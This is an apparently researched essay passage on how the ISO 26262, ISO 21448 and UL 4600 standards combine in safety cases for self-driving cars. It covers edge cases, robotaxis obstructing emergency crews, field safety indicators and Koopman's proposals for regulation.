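It is debatable whether this car has left its ODD. ISO takes "designed" in the definition of the ODD to mean "specified", so if the specification allows construction zones, the worker is inside the ODD. The missing training data would have caused a performance insufficiency, with yellow clothing as the triggering condition. On that reading, the worker is one more unknown hazardous scenario, and the objection overlaps heavily with the one about rare surprises. But it adds that the car must be able to detect that something is wrong before a developer can rely on slowing down or stopping to handle many undiscovered hazards.

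Software that flags unfamiliar inputs might help, but Koopman considers the problem far from solved because machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. Some edge cases also contain only familiar objects. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then drive on. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, so a detector for unfamiliar objects would probably flag neither scene.

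Robotaxi companies have turned to remote assistants, people the car can contact when it is uncertain. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, points out that the car must first detect the edge case and reduce the immediate risk. A skilled person must then be available, understand the scene and have the authority to act. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a robotaxi queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the robotaxi passed the stopped bus, as three human drivers had also done. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 explicitly covers remote assistance that can create safety hazards, so a developer following it should be considering this kind of error.

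### Harm without a crash

Stopping when unsure makes a car less likely to hit someone, but it can leave the car blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by early August 2023, according to press coverage that Koopman and Widen cite, and the fire department's count had reached 74 by the end of the month. These incidents delayed crews and distracted them during emergencies, though nobody definitively showed that any incident injured a person.

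Other incidents involved no collision with a person or vehicle either. Robotaxis dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and many cars were stranded on a street unrelated to the event when they lost their connection.

The San Francisco counts show that the problem kept recurring, but without mileage or a comparison with human drivers, who also get in the way of fire engines, we can't tell whether robotaxis are worse.

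Koopman and Widen say that ISO 21448 emphasises the vehicle's behaviour and generally assumes that losses will come mainly from crashes. This is a fair criticism of the emphasis, but the standard's definitions can also cover other losses. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, and harm could include the death of someone whose ambulance arrived late. A conscientious developer could therefore list blocking an emergency vehicle as a hazard.

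Rating that hazard would be harder. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asked how a design team could assign a consequence to blocking a fire truck. The consequence depends on where the truck is going and what has happened there, which the team can't know in advance.

For this reason, Koopman and Widen would rather set rules for the car's behaviour than calculate the harm. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the software estimates no risk of collision. It might also have to avoid a road where another robotaxi has got stuck. A developer can test whether a car follows such rules without estimating how many lives they save.

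Rules could also address unevenly distributed harm. Of the 74 fire department reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen note that it is also one of the country's busiest areas for emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration. But an analysis that only adds up probability and severity wouldn't show who bears the risk.

Even a simple rule about fire engines depends on the car recognising one and responding in time. In one incident Koopman and Widen describe, a passenger was hurt when a robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine that was crossing on red with its lights and siren on.

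## How UL 4600 is meant to combine the standards in one safety case

### A framework for other standards

A company can finish its ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 work and still have two sets of documents that barely refer to each other. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman called UL 4600 an "umbrella framework" for making sure that the other standards contribute to acceptable safety for the whole system. UL 4600 does not replace or require either standard.

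UL's scope text for the current edition of UL 4600 allows work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to count towards the safety case, as long as the product falls within the scope of those standards. It also allows developers to use different functional safety standards for different subsystems. For example, a company might follow ISO 26262 for the brakes and a general industrial standard for depot equipment, then argue that each is good enough for its part of the item.

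UL 4600 allows this flexibility because it sets criteria for judging a safety case and leaves the design process to the developer. The first edition's scope text requires some specific work, such as a log of hazards, but it accepts any reasonable method of finding those hazards and doesn't require a V-model. Engineers can therefore put the faults from their ISO 26262 analysis and the triggering conditions from their SOTIF analysis in the same log.

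An annex maps clauses of the other standards to UL 4600, but the first edition's mapping was incomplete. Radlak and colleagues found that it covered only some clauses of ISO 26262's Part 5, on hardware, and Part 8, on supporting processes such as change management. It omitted Part 6, on software, where machine learning causes the most problems. UL has revised the standard twice since then, so the criticism may no longer apply. Developers can still use evidence from clauses the annex doesn't map, but someone has to work out where it belongs in the argument.

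Radlak and colleagues, most of whom worked for the safety consultancy exida, also doubted that machine learning needed its own standard. They preferred to add machine-learning tasks to the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, because a new standard would take years to negotiate and might duplicate or contradict existing ones. UL 4600 partly avoids this problem because, according to its scope text, it does not redefine existing standards. But the approach Radlak and colleagues preferred would still leave nobody responsible for matters outside ISO 26262, such as unforecast snow.

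### The snow example

Snow can cause problems that fall under each of the three standards. In the following example, the first two steps are invented and the third comes from UL's scope text.

A self-driving car has a heater that keeps ice off its front camera. If the heater fails and the lens ices over, ISO 26262 applies because the heater has malfunctioned. The engineers rate the hazard and add a temperature sensor so that the car pulls over if the heater stops working.

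Now suppose the heater works and the lens is clear, but falling snow hides the lane markings and the software misses some pedestrians. Nothing has broken, but under ISO 21448 the weak perception is a functional insufficiency and the snow is a triggering condition. The developer can't improve the software enough before launch and therefore excludes snow from the operational design domain.

If snow that wasn't forecast falls during a trip, the developer needs the UL 4600 argument that stopping in the lane is safe enough and rare enough.

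Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a year, averaging five miles each. The developer expects unforecast snow to cause ten stops in a lane each year, and estimates that one such stop in 1,000 leads to a serious crash. That is 0.01 serious crashes in 5 million miles, or one per 500 million miles. If the developer wants to match the New York taxis' rate of one per 134 million miles, these stops alone account for just over a quarter of the serious crashes it can allow. Whether that is acceptable depends on all the other ways the car could crash.

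Putting everything in one safety case may also reveal a conflict between the first and third steps. The engineers may have given the heater fault a low exposure rating because the car isn't supposed to drive in snow. But the argument for stopping in the lane depends on the camera still having a clear view when snow begins, which is when the heater matters most. A reviewer who reads both arguments has a reasonable chance of noticing the conflict, though UL 4600 can't guarantee it.

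### Prompts, total risk and wider losses

UL 4600's prompt elements are meant to make such omissions less likely. Mobility Engineering lists four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) adds a fifth category, pitfalls.

Koopman told Mobility Engineering that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters". UL 4600's scope text is a little stricter because it requires developers to consider every prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable.

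One of UL's examples is a fire that has drawn a crowd into the street. Hoses are on the ground, burning debris is falling, the traffic signals are out, and injured people are calling driverless cars to take them to hospital. The car doesn't have to be able to carry them, but its developer has to have thought about what it would do there. This requirement seems useful given what happened with fire crews in San Francisco.

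UL 4600's list of prompts can't include surprises nobody has imagined, and a company could work through it as mechanically as some work through ISO 26262. The developer also still has to do the engineering. Nat Beuse of Uber told Mobility Engineering, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

UL 4600 also judges risk differently. By Koopman and Widen's summary of its definitions, an item is safe if the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable for the item as a whole. But adding up the risks is only "highly recommended", so a developer may be able to argue for the total another way.

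The definition of a loss is broader than ISO 26262's definition of harm, which covers only people. A loss also includes damage to property or the environment and the injury or death of animals. A robotaxi that ruins a fire hose has caused a loss even if nobody is hurt. Delaying a fire engine is harder to classify, because the delay itself does no damage.

### Checking the argument after launch

The snow argument could be well written but rest on a wrong assumption about the weather. UL 4600 therefore requires Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs), which compare field measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the safety case. Edge Case Research's *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) lists questions for these indicators, including whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the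 developer should find the cause and fix it.

In the invented fleet, one indicator could be the number of stops caused by unforecast snow, with a threshold somewhat above the expected ten per million trips. Suppose the cars make 40 such stops in the first year. At one serious crash per 1,000 stops, the company should expect only 0.04 crashes, so it has probably seen none. But these stops alone now imply one serious crash per 125 million miles, which is worse than the taxis' rate for all causes. The company can detect this problem from the indicator long before it could from crash statistics. It might respond by withdrawing its cars earlier when snow is possible or finding safer places for them to stop.

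However, an indicator can mislead if it depends on the system it is checking. A car that fails to recognise snow won't stop for it, so the count of stops will stay low and the safety case will look better than it should. The company could check for this by comparing the stops with independent weather records.

UL 4600 also requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment of the safety case for conformance, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement. In his 2021 answers, Koopman described the self-assessment as the substantive technical review, done by people on the development team, and the independent assessment as mainly an audit of whether the safety case was complete and traceable. The second edition has since given independent assessors more technical work.

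Koopman encouraged companies to hire an outside firm for the independent assessment. He told Mobility Engineering that after the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". There is no special certificate, and a company need not announce that it conforms. More recently, ULSE has said that companies may use UL 4600 as guidance, and it notes that Waymo and the self-driving truck company Aurora refer to the standard in documents about their safety cases. Referring to a standard is a much weaker commitment than conforming to it, and outsiders often can't tell which a company is doing.

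### What UL 4600 leaves to others

UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, so the developer in the snow example chose for itself to match the New York taxis. An assessor can object that the reasoning is poor, but has no official figure to hold the developer to. The scope text also leaves out ethical questions such as how to compare the severity of different losses, even though adding up risks requires that comparison.

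UL 4600 excludes human supervision, including by safety drivers in prototypes, and this exclusion also affects driverless fleets that use remote staff. In the Austin school bus case, a developer following UL 4600 would have to identify the remote assistant's contribution to safety, but the standard doesn't specify how to make sure that the assistant understands the picture and gives the right answer. ISO 21448 explicitly covers hazards from remote assistance, so a developer who used only UL 4600 might miss some of them.

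UL 4600's coverage of cybersecurity is limited to requiring a security plan and giving some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. UL Solutions, which sells safety assessments, therefore bases a complete safety case on ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

ISO's own system-level document, ISO/TS 5083, overlaps with UL 4600. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan recommend using both. They say UL 4600 concentrates on the structured argument and its evidence, across the vehicle, infrastructure and processes. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of the driving system in more detail, including risk criteria and validation metrics. It also calls for a safety case and for monitoring after deployment, so these ideas no longer distinguish UL 4600 as clearly as they did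 in 2020. The two could still complement each other, since a team needs validation results before it can use them in an argument.

### Koopman's criticism of his own standard

By 2024, Koopman was also criticising UL 4600. He and Widen pointed out that it leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever creates the safety case. A developer could choose a weak goal, then show rigorously that the car meets it.

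They also objected to the definition of a safety case, which UL 4600 takes from a British defence standard. The definition calls for an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An autonomous car also has to cope when it leaves that environment, or when nobody has fully described it. The rest of UL 4600 partly makes up for this, since the snow example requires an argument about conditions outside the operational design domain. But that example concerns a limit the developer knows about, so it helps less with unknown limits, such as the car's failure to recognise people in yellow clothing.

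Koopman and Widen's proposed definitions replace the single goal of low risk with a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A constraint might cap the total risk or the risk from one hazard, require the car to be safer than human drivers, or forbid certain patterns of harm. A system is acceptable only if its safety case shows that it meets every constraint. The new definition of a loss includes "negative societal externalities", which would cover the delayed fire engine.

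They also change UL 4600's wording so that a safety case must be "sound" rather than "valid". In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. If the estimate of how often snow falls were wrong, the snow argument would still be valid, but it would not be sound.

One of their hypothetical cases, in which automated driving halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, shows why reducing total risk might not be enough. The United States had an estimated 42,795 road deaths in 2022 and 7,342 pedestrian deaths in 2021. With those figures as a rough baseline, total deaths would fall to about 21,400 while pedestrian deaths would rise to about 14,700. Pedestrians' share of deaths would grow from about a sixth to more than two thirds. Judged only by total deaths, this would be a great success, but a constraint against shifting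 risk onto pedestrians would rule it out.

In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman called safety a "multi-constraint satisfaction problem". He said developers should first achieve acceptable results on net risk, risk transfer, negligent driving, specific dangerous behaviours, and ethics and equity, and only then optimise for whatever else they want, including profit.

This seems better than letting developers define safety for themselves, but somebody still has to choose the constraints. Pedestrians, passengers and fire departments may have conflicting demands. Koopman and Widen say that the constraints must reflect the people who must find the safety acceptable, but they don't give a procedure for settling disagreements. They present the definitions as the start of a discussion.

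Koopman was still promoting the 2024 definitions a year later. The abstract of a May 2025 talk at the ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, *Understanding self-driving vehicle safety* (2025), describes current standards frameworks and their definitions as "likely to be inadequate" for ensuring safety. In June, his slides for *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* repeated the definitions almost unchanged. He also hypothesized that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If he is right, a company could have excellent statistics and still lose public trust over a crash that looks stupid. The slides include no survey evidence for this. The current edition of UL 4600 doesn't include the definitions because he and Widen published them after it came out.

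### Should the standards be compulsory?

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, submitted to a House subcommittee on 26 July 2023, Koopman (2023) had already proposed that every automated vehicle on US roads be required to conform to UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as well as to ISO/SAE 21434 and SAE J3018, a standard for safe road testing. Manufacturers would certify their own conformance, so the government wouldn't have to approve each safety case.

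Koopman based the proposal on a December 2020 Department of Transportation notice, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (85 FR 78058). He described the framework as requiring companies to follow their own industry's safety practices and standards. However, the notice was an early request for comments and did not contain a draft rule.

In his testimony, Koopman listed industry arguments against more regulation, including that US rules were already holding back the technology, that liability law was enough, and that manufacturers already followed industry standards. He replied that no US rule prevented anyone from developing a safe computer driver, and that product liability cases are expensive and difficult to pursue. He also said that companies didn't claim to follow their own industry's standards and that some rejected them. Koopman opposes the industry arguments, so his summaries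 may not present the best case for them.

Koopman answered the claim that regulation stifles innovation by pointing to Mercedes-Benz, which launched a car with level 3 automation in Europe before the United States. He credited a United Nations regulation that let the company get its system certified before putting it on the road. This is decent evidence that clear rules can help a manufacturer, but it comes from one company. It also supports official certification better than it supports Koopman's proposal that companies certify themselves.

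A requirement to follow UL 4600 might achieve little by itself if a company could set its own safety goal, have an employee assess the argument and keep the result private. Koopman also wanted more crash and incident reporting, a legal duty of care for computer drivers equal to that of human drivers, and continued state power over driving behaviour. A company with a weak safety case would then have more to fear from the courts and its published record.

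In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and test them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. UL 4600 can't offer that certainty because it has no pass mark. NHTSA plans to begin by asking for comments and hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. It is also removing rules written for human drivers, and in June it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

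Other US proposals address specific problems. The Department of Transportation urged developers to find fixes for vehicles that can't safely interact with first responders, which it called a danger to the public (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). Later in July, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to standardise what companies must do when their vehicles encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). States have been writing their own rules for driverless trucks amid public pushback and litigation (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). In October, federal regulators proposed a new category of lights, possibly green-blue, to mark driverless cars (Claims Journal, 2026, *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean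 a Driverless Car*).

Behaviour tests have an advantage over a private safety case because a regulator can see whether a car pulls over for a fire engine. They also resemble the rules that Koopman and Widen proposed for such situations. But a regulator can test only a limited number of situations, and a developer could tune its software to pass those tests. A car might respond correctly to every fire engine on a test track even if its operator had no plan for unforecast snow.
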